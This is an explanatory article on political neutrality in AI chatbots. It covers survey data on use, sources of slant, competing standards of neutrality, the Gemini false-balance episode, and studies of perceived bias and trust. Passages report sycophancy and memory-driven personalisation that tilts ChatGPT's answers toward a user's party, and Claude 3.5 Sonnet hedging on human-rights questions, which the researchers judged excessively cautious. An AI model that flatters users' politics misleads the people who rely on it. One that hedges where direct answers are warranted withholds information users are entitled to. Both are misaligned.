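# Political neutrality in AI chatbots and how it affects users' trust

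## Political balance, perceived bias and trust: the basic ideas

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. People ask them about recipes and tax forms, but also about immigration, tariffs and whom to vote for. Companies that offer chatbots must therefore decide how they should handle questions on which users disagree. A chatbot can lay out the main positions, argue for one, decline to answer, or fit its answer to the person asking. These are choices about political neutrality, which broadly means not favouring some political views over others, although people disagree about what that requires in practice.

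Users rarely see the company's policy. They form an impression of whether the chatbot leans left or right from its answers and from what they hear about the company. Even if that impression is wrong, it can affect how much they believe of what the chatbot tells them.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults now use chatbots. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 49% said they use a chatbot, including 24% who said they do so daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the summer of 2024, 33% said they had *ever* used one. The older question also counted people who had tried a chatbot and stopped, so the real rise is probably at least 16 percentage points.

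The Pew survey found that Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at nearly the same rate (49% and 50%, counting people who lean toward each party). ChatGPT is the most widely used, reaching 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. One company's decision about how to answer a question on abortion therefore reaches a large share of the country, including people from both parties.

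Any single estimate of chatbot use needs some caution, because the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put daily chatbot use at 11%, less than half of Pew's estimate for the same year. Wording also affects estimates of news use. When Pew's February survey asked adults whether they use chatbots to get news, 13% said yes. An earlier survey, described in Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, asked how often they do so, and 2% answered "often", 7% "sometimes" and 16% "rarely", so a quarter of adults reported at least some use.

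Estimates of chatbot use for election information vary even more, from 8% to 40% of US adults. Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of 5,273 adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in mid-October. The 40% figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, which Princeton University researchers cite in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In a May 2026 poll by the firm Change Research, 15% of 1,892 respondents, weighted to match registered voters, planned to seek political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).

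These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Pew asked what people were doing at the time, while Change Research asked a more politically engaged group what they intended to do. A question about having used "AI" for election information covers a longer period, and some respondents may count the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of adults in Pew's February survey said they read. The percentage also depends on the group measured, since Pew's 8% of all adults is 15% of chatbot users. Pew's figure is the safest estimate of deliberate chatbot use during a campaign, and it still represents roughly 20 million people. It leaves out everyone who asks about tariffs or policing but doesn't think of that as election research.

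According to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere. Pew also found that 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, or about 3% of all adults. The group was small (427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points), but the share who were fact-checking is large even allowing for that. Someone who checks a news story against a chatbot is treating the chatbot, at least for that moment, as the better authority.

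### Where a chatbot's political behaviour comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word across a large collection of text from web pages, books, newspapers and forums. The collection includes a great deal of political writing, but it is not representative of the public, since some groups write and publish far more than others. After this training alone, a model has no settled politics. It will continue a text in the political voice of its opening, whether that is a conservative editorial or a socialist pamphlet. When a request doesn't lean either way, the training data still affect which facts, phrases and arguments the model produces most readily.

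Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgements, and AI models following written guidelines make others. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant with recognisable habits, including political ones. Some of these political habits are deliberate, as when the guidelines favour answers that present several views and withhold an opinion. Others can arise by accident. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer those that match their own politics, the model will drift towards those politics. If they prefer answers that agree with whoever is asking, the training encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Together, the two stages of training produce the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when nobody has given it special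 political instructions.

In a finished product, the company adds to the model's defaults with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The company can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model, and most users never read it. A school, newspaper or campaign that builds a chatbot on a company's model can usually write its own system prompt too, so the same model may refuse to discuss candidates in one product and argue for one of them in another.

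The last influence is the user, who sometimes asks openly for partisan help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat named Taylor, who asked Claude to find well-regarded progressive groups and to help with strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Taylor wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Read by itself, that answer would seem partisan, but Taylor had asked for advice on achieving a partisan aim.

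Personalisation, which is less visible, means adapting answers to stored or inferred information about the user, for instance from earlier conversations kept in memory. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project measured its political effect by having 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races send the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model graders (AI models used to score AI answers) then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden from them. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale.

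That is a small shift, and the analysis is preliminary, but shifts in individual cases could be much larger. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. A single number therefore cannot describe the politics of ChatGPT, because its answers depend on the model, the system prompt, the wording of the question and the user's account.

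### Slant, perceived slant and trust

In everyday talk, the word "bias" covers several things that can occur separately. Slant here means an answer's tendency to favour one political side. It is a property of the text, so in principle one could measure it without asking users for their opinions. Perceived slant is the political lean that users say they see in an answer or a model, and two people can report opposite leans in the same paragraph. Epistemic trust means relying on a source when forming one's beliefs, and it can be strong or weak whatever the text is like.

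Suppose a tenant who supports a local rent-control measure asks two chatbots about it. The first gives the cases for and against at equal length, with sound figures for both. The second says only true things, but it gives the case for the measure, mentions one weak objection and leaves out the serious ones. The first answer includes several paragraphs against a cause that seems plainly right to the tenant, who concludes that this chatbot sides with landlords. The second chatbot seems sensible and well informed, so the tenant goes back to it with the next question about housing.

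Here the tenant has lost trust in the fair chatbot and gained trust in the slanted one. A landlord who asked the same two chatbots the same question might well notice the second one's slant immediately, and might also complain that the first was too kind to rent control. We could not learn much about the first chatbot's answer from either person's complaint. Equal annoyance on both sides would not show that the answer was neutral either, since a careless answer can also annoy everyone.

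Both trust and distrust can therefore be mistaken. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the source is. The tenant trusts the second chatbot too much and the first too little, and would need to correct both. How much trust is warranted can also vary by topic. The tenant could reasonably rely on either chatbot for the date of the vote but look elsewhere for the arguments. An answer to a contested question can be unreliable even if every sentence is accurate, because it can mislead by what it omits.

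This distinction matters for developers because a company that wanted only for its chatbot to be trusted might do well to have it tell tenants and landlords what each group already believes. Both groups might trust the chatbot more, even as it became a worse guide to their dispute. This would look like a success in a survey that measured only the level of trust.

### From a developer's choice to a user's belief

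One can picture the whole subject as a chain:

developer's choice → answer → perceived slant → trust → belief

A developer's decision about how a chatbot should handle politics could plausibly affect users' beliefs through a series of steps, though any of them can fail. The decision shapes the chatbot's answers. Users judge whether those answers lean politically, and their judgment affects how much they rely on the chatbot. That reliance then affects what they end up believing.

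A developer may instruct a chatbot to be balanced and still get slanted answers, either because of biases learned in training or because the chatbot's memory of the user tilts its replies toward that user's views. Finding out whether the instructions work requires testing the answers.

The link between a chatbot's answer and the user's perception of bias is weaker. A user normally sees one reply, in one account, and has nothing to compare it with. In the Princeton audit, outright recommendations were very rare (2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice), and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. Readers can notice that only if they know what a fuller answer would have contained, and people often ask a chatbot about a candidate because they lack that knowledge. Answers are also hard to check. In AP-NORC's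 *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Users can see a lean where there is none, too, as the tenant did.

Perceiving a political lean in a chatbot need not destroy trust. The lean may put off opponents and reassure sympathisers, and some people will notice it but keep using the chatbot because the answer is useful. Taylor, for example, asked for progressive sources and presumably knew the advice would lean that way.

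Trusting a chatbot is also different from believing what it says. People may rate a chatbot as untrustworthy and still find one of its arguments convincing, since they can judge the argument on its merits. They may also learn nothing from a chatbot they trust completely, because it only repeated what they already thought. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people learned, and an experiment on persuasion does not by itself show whether anyone trusted the source.

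People can also form a view of a chatbot's politics without reading its answers. They may read news stories about the company, know its owner's politics, or hear a politician call its product biased. Pew's figures on the half of adults who do not use chatbots suggest how much opinion forms this way. Among these non-users, 45% said distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for not using them, and another 30% said it was a minor one. Some may have tried a chatbot and been disappointed, but many may have read few answers or none. The question was about accuracy, not political lean, but a reputation for leaning left or right could spread in the same way. That reputation could also affect how people read the answers, since someone who has heard that a company is partisan may look for bias in a balanced reply. A developer who changes only the answers may therefore not change these people's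 views.

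## What political neutrality could mean for a chatbot

Developers who want a neutral chatbot must first decide what a neutral answer would look like. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) notes that Anthropic wants Claude to be "even-handed" and that xAI has described Grok as "politically neutral". Neither description specifies what the chatbot should write when someone asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Researchers have now extended that argument to language models, and some of them think neutrality cannot be achieved.

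### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no chatbot can be fully neutral. They first argue that neutrality itself rests on values. Giving every side a hearing expresses a belief in tolerance and civility, and some political movements reject both. A chatbot that treats such a movement as one view among many therefore rejects the movement's central claim.

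A chatbot can't become neutral by taking moderate positions either, because moderate views are also political. Saying nothing doesn't help, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, as when a country stays out of a war between a large neighbour and a small one. Nobody could confirm that a chatbot was neutral, because that would require knowing either how millions of conversations will influence politics or what its developers really intended.

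Fisher and colleagues also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. A model picks up leanings in training. It also generates text partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Some of these points are stronger than others. That neutrality rests on values is a weak objection, since a referee who believes in the rules of football can still be impartial between the teams. The lack of a neutral middle is a problem only for a chatbot that aims for the middle. Nobody can read intentions or foresee every effect, but a tester can compare the answers a chatbot gives to opposing sides. The point about inaction is harder to rebut, because someone who gets no answer from a chatbot still has only what the louder side has already told them.

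Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality, because people can reasonably disagree about politics and should be free to make up their own minds. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight techniques for approximating it.

### Eight approximations and their costs

The techniques apply to a single answer, to a whole system (all of one chatbot's answers), or to the market of all models. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on five qualities: utility, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (users' control over what information they get).

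| Level | Technique | What it involves | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to respond | Utility, user agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It gives related information but doesn't answer the question | Clarity, user agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It may take a side, but labels the answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
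| System | Uniform neutrality | It responds in the same way whoever is asking | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete, and users choose | Safety, clarity |

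Uniform neutrality comes closest to having all five qualities. Its good rating for fairness needs qualifying, though, because a chatbot that argued for abolition to every user would treat them all alike and still favour one side.

Refusal is clear and safe, but it frustrates people and can withhold something important, such as an explanation of a minority group's legal rights. It is also biased if the chatbot refuses one side's requests more often than the other's. Avoidance gives the user a little more information. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, the chatbot might reply that the current share is 30%, but some users would take that as an endorsement.

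Reasonable pluralism gives users the most information, but it makes answers long and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. A duty to present several views can also backfire. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy. A chatbot developer under similar pressure might make its chatbot avoid controversy too.

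Transparency, such as warning users that an answer leans left, doesn't remove the bias. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

Reflective neutrality is named after the way therapists repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. It is an odd item on the list, because a chatbot that tells everyone they are right is sycophantic. Fisher and colleagues accept that it could reinforce users' biases and reduce their contact with opposing views. The Princeton researchers measured a mild form of reflective neutrality in ChatGPT, which shifted slightly towards users' own parties when its memory was on.

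Under neutrality through diversity, each chatbot can have a political leaning, and competition among them provides the balance. American newspapers once worked this way. Hall reports that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a connection to a party. For chatbots, the market would need models with different leanings, and users would need to know how each one leaned. Fisher and colleagues thought neither condition held in 2025, when most models leaned liberal and few developers documented political bias. Even if more varied models were available, people might still not read a range of views, since ChatGPT reaches far more Americans than any competitor.

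### One question under several standards

Hall and two colleagues asked several models, "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" They then showed the answers to Americans, who considered one from Alibaba's Qwen slanted left, one from Amazon's Nova slanted right and one from Gemini neutral. A developer trying to write the ideal answer would also need to choose between competing standards of neutrality.

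The simplest way for a chatbot to be neutral is to decline to answer political questions. If a user asked about the death penalty, it would say only that it takes no position. Nobody could accuse it of arguing for or against executions, but a user who wanted to understand the debate would not learn anything about it from the reply.

A chatbot could also aim for the midpoint of opinion, but on this question a midpoint is hard to find. A country that executes only the worst murderers still has the death penalty, so that policy is not halfway between keeping it and abolishing it. The chatbot could instead follow the typical citizen. If 55% of the public favoured executions, so would the median citizen, and the chatbot would present the majority's position as neutral. In a country where most people opposed executions, the same rule would have it argue for abolition. Hall favours something like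 this. He would base models' default worldview on the American public and not leave it to governments or technology executives. But *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody has settled whose opinions a general-purpose model like ChatGPT should match.

An average score at the midpoint can also mislead testers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes three different chatbots that could all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The first refuses every question, and testers score each refusal as a 5. The second gives everyone the same balanced answer. The third tells liberals and conservatives what each group wants to hear, so its average may not match any answer a user received.

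Under a standard of equal treatment, a chatbot's own position matters less than how well it serves each side. If one user asks for a speech in favour of abolition and another asks for one in favour of retention, the chatbot should be equally willing to write both, and the speeches should be equally thorough and well argued. A tester can check this by swapping the side named in the request and comparing the results. But the standard gives little guidance on how to answer a user who asks which side is right, and a chatbot could meet it by refusing both speeches or writing both badly.

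Some critics also object to equal treatment when one side has much more power, because it can leave the existing order in place. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality as the highest approval that both sides give equally. They reply to this objection that people often disagree about which side has the power. Their reply is fair when the imbalance is in dispute, but weaker when it is obvious.

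### Covering every reasonable view

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard, Overton pluralism, which requires a response to include every reasonable answer. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A response about the death penalty would have to include, among other views, the belief that some murderers deserve to die, the fear of executing an innocent person, and religious objections to killing.

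Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a number, the OvertonScore. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. For every question, participants wrote down their own view and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. For each question,

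coverage = number of viewpoints covered ÷ number of viewpoints found

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all the questions, so it runs from 0 to 1. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it. The program found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one group with mixed views (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a weighted coverage of 0.66.

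The eight models, which date from 2025 or slightly earlier, had OvertonScores between 0.35 and 0.41. Pooling the best of all eight would have raised the score only to 0.69.

In the death penalty results, the models' ranking depends on whether viewpoints are weighted by how many participants hold them. The program found nine viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered six, the most of any model, but only 46% of participants held them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 covered two each, and only 3.3% of participants held Claude's two. About 60 people answered each question, so 3.3% is two people, and each of Claude's viewpoints belonged to a single person. The unweighted score counts such a view as much as one that half the public holds. Weighting also moves GPT-4.1, which covered three viewpoints held by 41% of participants, ahead of DeepSeek R1, which covered four held by 7%.

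Covering more views doesn't always make an answer better for the reader. Stray and colleagues object that the score keeps rising as an answer adds views, even though the answer becomes harder to read and some people may like it less for including their opponents' views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can look more pluralistic by adding views that have no real support. The OvertonScore neither rewards nor penalises these additions. Such flaws matter more now that developers can train models directly for coverage, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates. Coverage can also depend on the user, as in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), where models covered fewer views once they had information about the user's beliefs.

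Covering more views may not make a chatbot seem neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings of perceived slant for seven models, and models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off between coverage and perceived neutrality, but the result is plausible because a bland centrist answer can leave out most views without seeming partisan.

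The user who asked about the death penalty could therefore get a polite refusal, a qualified defence of executions or a long answer covering nine viewpoints, and the developer could call any of them neutral.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Balance is easiest to defend when a question has no correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. But evidence and popular opinion can conflict. If a third of the public still believes a claim that researchers have disproved, the claim still qualifies as "reasonable" based on its popularity.

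A more familiar way to decide when balance is appropriate is to separate questions of fact, which evidence could in principle answer, from questions of value, which depend on what people care about. The choice between abolishing and keeping the death penalty involves both. Whether executions deter murder is a question of fact, though a hard one to study, while whether a murderer deserves to die is a question of value. Someone who supports executions because they expect them to save lives might change sides after seeing good evidence that they don't, but someone who supports them as deserved punishment would have no reason to.

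Stray and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, argue that facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly. People's values affect which sources and methods they find credible, and learning about a policy's consequences can change their values. A single word can also combine the two. Calling an execution "cruel", for example, both describes and condemns it. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes over facts are about which sources to believe and how to interpret them.

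They also reject the idea that a neutral chatbot is one that changes nobody's mind. Such a chatbot would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

### False balance and the Gemini example

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. In a well-known case from February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that it was not possible to say, mentioned criticism of Musk's tweets and the millions of deaths Hitler caused, and left individuals to decide for themselves. The pollster Nate Silver posted the exchange, and BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* was among the articles that ridiculed it. Google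 soon fixed this particular failure, according to Hall. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Wall Street Journal said it could not get the same response from Gemini's paid version.

Gemini's answer already included the decisive fact, but it lacked the judgement that killing millions of people is worse than posting tasteless jokes. Almost everyone shares that judgement, but it is still one of value, so a rule to answer questions of fact and balance questions of value would not have prevented the mistake. Sorensen and colleagues' definition would have prevented it, because under that definition an answer can be correct by virtue of overwhelming agreement.

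False balance does more harm when readers know little about the subject, because they may take two paragraphs of equal length as a sign that experts are evenly split. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information can differ between political camps, so a chatbot that must represent both equally may repeat misinformation. Hall concludes that models should say so when the evidence is overwhelming. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could also state how much support each view has, although they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this.

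More recent models seem less prone to Gemini's mistake. In 2026, Timoneda tested six systems on climate change and Nazism, and five kept the same position whatever the user believed. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families did not shift to false balance when users voiced scepticism about science. The Llama model asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as strongly as before.

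When a chatbot is made to answer firmly, its developer may treat a political judgement as settled. Timoneda's test gave its top score on climate change to answers that warming is human-caused and serious. The cause is a scientific finding, but calling warming "serious" involves some weighing of harms, and recommending a carbon tax would move from science to policy. Fisher and colleagues decided in their own test that questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of these questions, and the researchers regarded this as excessive caution. Giving several views would be absurd on slavery, which the Declaration forbids, but the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, where several views would be sensible because some free-market conservatives would dispute that right.

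Procedural answers can also imply a political position. On Catalan independence, a chatbot might suggest that Spain and Catalonia resolve the matter within the constitutional framework. Timoneda scored that answer as leaning towards the unionists, because the framework is part of what separatists reject.

Stray and colleagues would reduce the developer's discretion by choosing which positions to include based on how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded quarter of the population would be entitled to one of them. They argue that factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy, but they would make exceptions to the rule for cases such as incitement to violence. A popular falsehood could be included under this rule. They expect that readers would rate misleading arguments lower and so push answers towards accuracy, but they have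 not tested this.

Hall prefers to leave the judgement with developers and make it visible. Companies would document when a model defaults to neutrality, when it asserts a conclusion and how they audited that distinction. A user who thought a question was still open could then find out that the company treats it as settled, although the classification itself would still not be neutral.

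## How people come to see a source as biased

Users judge an answer's neutrality by their own standards, though the developer may have good reasons for calling it neutral. Researchers were studying such judgements long before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments used news reports or remarks by other people, so the results can help predict how users will judge chatbots but are not direct evidence.

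### Expertise and trustworthiness

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University studied why a message persuades more people when it comes from one source than from another. They divided a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to know what is true, and trustworthiness, the willingness to say it. The audience's impression of each, which may be wrong, is what affects persuasion.

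If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, users have reason to doubt its expertise. If its answers seem slanted, users mainly doubt its trustworthiness, because they suspect the company of keeping some arguments out. A source can also seem more trustworthy than another but less expert. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) describes an experiment by Liu and Wei in which readers found news more objective when it carried an automated byline, but thought human authors had more expertise.

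### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into that part of the city. American television reported at length on how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments from this coverage, 36 minutes in total, and then had them fill in a questionnaire. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

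| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

In a 1985 study, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each side thought the broadcasts favoured the other, a pattern now called the hostile media effect. The two groups also disagreed about what the broadcasts contained. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, so knowing a subject well doesn't necessarily help someone recognise balanced coverage.

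The experiment doesn't show that the coverage was fair. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of its slant, and the neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group. But the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students could not both have been right about which side the broadcasts favoured.

The effect also seems to occur only when people have strong feelings. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, and 66% said the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and the campaign was over.

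Later experiments have found the effect in several countries and on topics from abortion to global warming. According to *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), a meta-analysis found it to be small to moderate. The effect can also depend on who readers think wrote the article. In an experiment by Gunther and Liebhart, people with strong views on genetically modified food saw marked bias in an article when they thought a journalist had written it, but the effect disappeared when they thought the author was a student. People might therefore also react differently to a chatbot.

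### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence so as to protect a conclusion one already favours. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which Vallone and colleagues summarise, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Participants accepted the evidence for their own side at face value and looked for flaws in the rest, and the two groups ended up further apart.

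Vallone and colleagues argue that the same habit can produce both this result and the hostile media effect, though the two seem to conflict. It can lead people to find support for their views in mixed evidence, as the participants did in 1979, and hostility in mixed coverage, as the students did in 1982. Someone who has spent years accepting evidence that suits their views and finding fault with the rest will come to believe that the facts overwhelmingly favour one side. A report that gives both sides equal weight then looks distorted to them, even if they remember its contents accurately.

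The data support this account, because the two groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the broadcasts had contained. The students therefore differed both in what they noticed and in what they considered fair coverage. By the same reasoning, clearer labels or a more careful layout could help chatbot users notice that an answer covers both sides, but would not satisfy a user who thinks the other side deserves less space.

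People's political loyalties also affect whether they object to a bias they have noticed. In *Political partisans are not really that concerned about political bias per se*, Dolan (2018) reported on research finding that partisans minded bias mainly when it harmed their own side. A company that relies on complaints to find slanted answers may therefore hear little from the users the slant favours.

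### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people judge machines using a heuristic, or mental shortcut. If a machine chose a news story, they assume without much thought that the machine was "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". The idea grew out of a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass. According to Waddell, participants rated news as higher in quality, but not as more credible, when they thought a computer had selected it. The original evidence for the shortcut was therefore fairly thin.

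If people assume that machines are objective, an AI byline should weaken the hostile media effect. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman tested this in 2021 with a Facebook preview of a news story about abortion. The AI byline strengthened people's belief that machines are objective, and people with that belief saw less hostile bias. But *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* points out that the preview contained only a neutral headline, so partisans had no opposing arguments to object to. *Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports the same pattern in two further experiments by the same team, with 235 and 279 US adults.

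*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* used a full article, which is a harder test. Across two experiments, 1,197 Americans read the same USA Today-style article on gun regulation, with three arguments for it and three against. The byline named a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. With JAMIE as the only author, perceived bias was 0.53 points lower on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 points lower in the second. Listing the two as co-authors made no overall difference.

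The reduction appeared only among people with negative or moderate attitudes to AI, although the researchers had expected people who liked AI to respond most. They suggest that the article was better than sceptics expected from a machine, which improved their view of its author. Both experiments left out people who couldn't correctly name the author afterwards, about a fifth of those recruited, so an AI label that readers barely notice would probably have less effect.

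Other experiments give less reason to expect a benefit. Waddell showed 820 people news with a human or an AI byline. They found the news with a human byline more authentic and more trustworthy, but the byline made no significant difference to the other nine outcomes. In *Algorithmic or Human Source?* (Jia and Liu, 2021), partisans disagreed about the bias of news stories regardless of the stated author. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but still trusted the humans more. A developer could therefore reduce perceived bias without increasing trust.

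### When staying neutral looks deceptive

A chatbot that gives both sides may also say that it has no position. People who say this can lose others' trust. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments with 4,383 participants. In one, a businessman considering a run for office was asked whether American football players should have to stand for the national anthem. He either said he couldn't take a side or disagreed with his audience. Participants who shared the audience's view rated their trust in him at an average of 3.25 out of 7 when he stayed neutral and 5.01 when he disagreed.

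Silver and Shaw found that speakers who declined to take sides seemed more liberal in front of a conservative audience and more conservative in front of a liberal one. They explain that a speaker who agreed with the audience would gain by saying so, and observers therefore infer that someone who won't answer probably disagrees and is hiding it.

The distrust also affected some decisions about money. Participants stated their view on gun ownership and then chose a partner for a game with real payouts. Given a choice between someone who had disagreed with them and someone who had declined to take a side, 61% chose the person who disagreed. But in a similar experiment that assigned partners at random, participants cooperated with the two kinds of partner at almost the same rate (73% and 71%).

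Neutrality reduced trust less when it didn't look like a tactic. People trusted a neutral judge more if he was about to retire (3.86) than if he was seeking re-election (3.19). A political candidate who wouldn't take a side on border security scored 3.04 on trust. When participants learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral, her score rose to 5.02, close to the 5.21 she got for openly opposing their view.

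Giving a reason for not taking sides also increased trust. When a new acquaintance simply declined to take sides on gun control, trust averaged 4.46. It averaged 4.97 when the person added that both sides had good arguments and 5.04 when they admitted to not knowing enough. Trust was highest, at 5.29, when the person openly disagreed. Admitting to not knowing enough made the person seem much less competent, while seeing merit on both sides made them seem better informed than someone who disagreed. If users judge chatbots the same way, a chatbot that sets out the arguments should lose less trust than one that only refuses.

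Silver and Shaw suspect that people may accept neutrality from judges and journalists because their jobs require it, but they did not test this. The judge in their experiment was an elected official giving an interview, not deciding a case. People might also accept neutrality from a chatbot if they came to see it as part of the chatbot's job.

Ruttan, DeCelles and Adams also found that people think less of those who stay neutral, but they doubt this is because people suspect them of holding the opposing view. In one study in *Indifferent or Impartial?*, people who read a Facebook post about affirmative action rated a neutral author as less honest than one who disagreed with them (4.14 against 4.64 out of 7), though about equally trustworthy. Adams said in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) that people see someone neutral as "basically as immoral as someone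 who holds an opposing viewpoint".

The effect on moral ratings remained when the researchers adjusted for what participants thought the author really believed, but this may not rule out Silver and Shaw's explanation. If supporters of affirmative action suspected that the author opposed it, and opponents suspected that the author supported it, their suspicions would shift the measure in opposite directions, and adjusting for it could miss the effect of both.

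Staying out of a conversation may be safer than declaring oneself neutral. The Rotman School of Management reports that participants in this research judged people who stayed out to be as moral as people who agreed with them. But a chatbot can't stay out unnoticed when a user has just asked it a question. It is more like Silver and Shaw's businessman, whose silence was conspicuous because a reporter wanted an answer.

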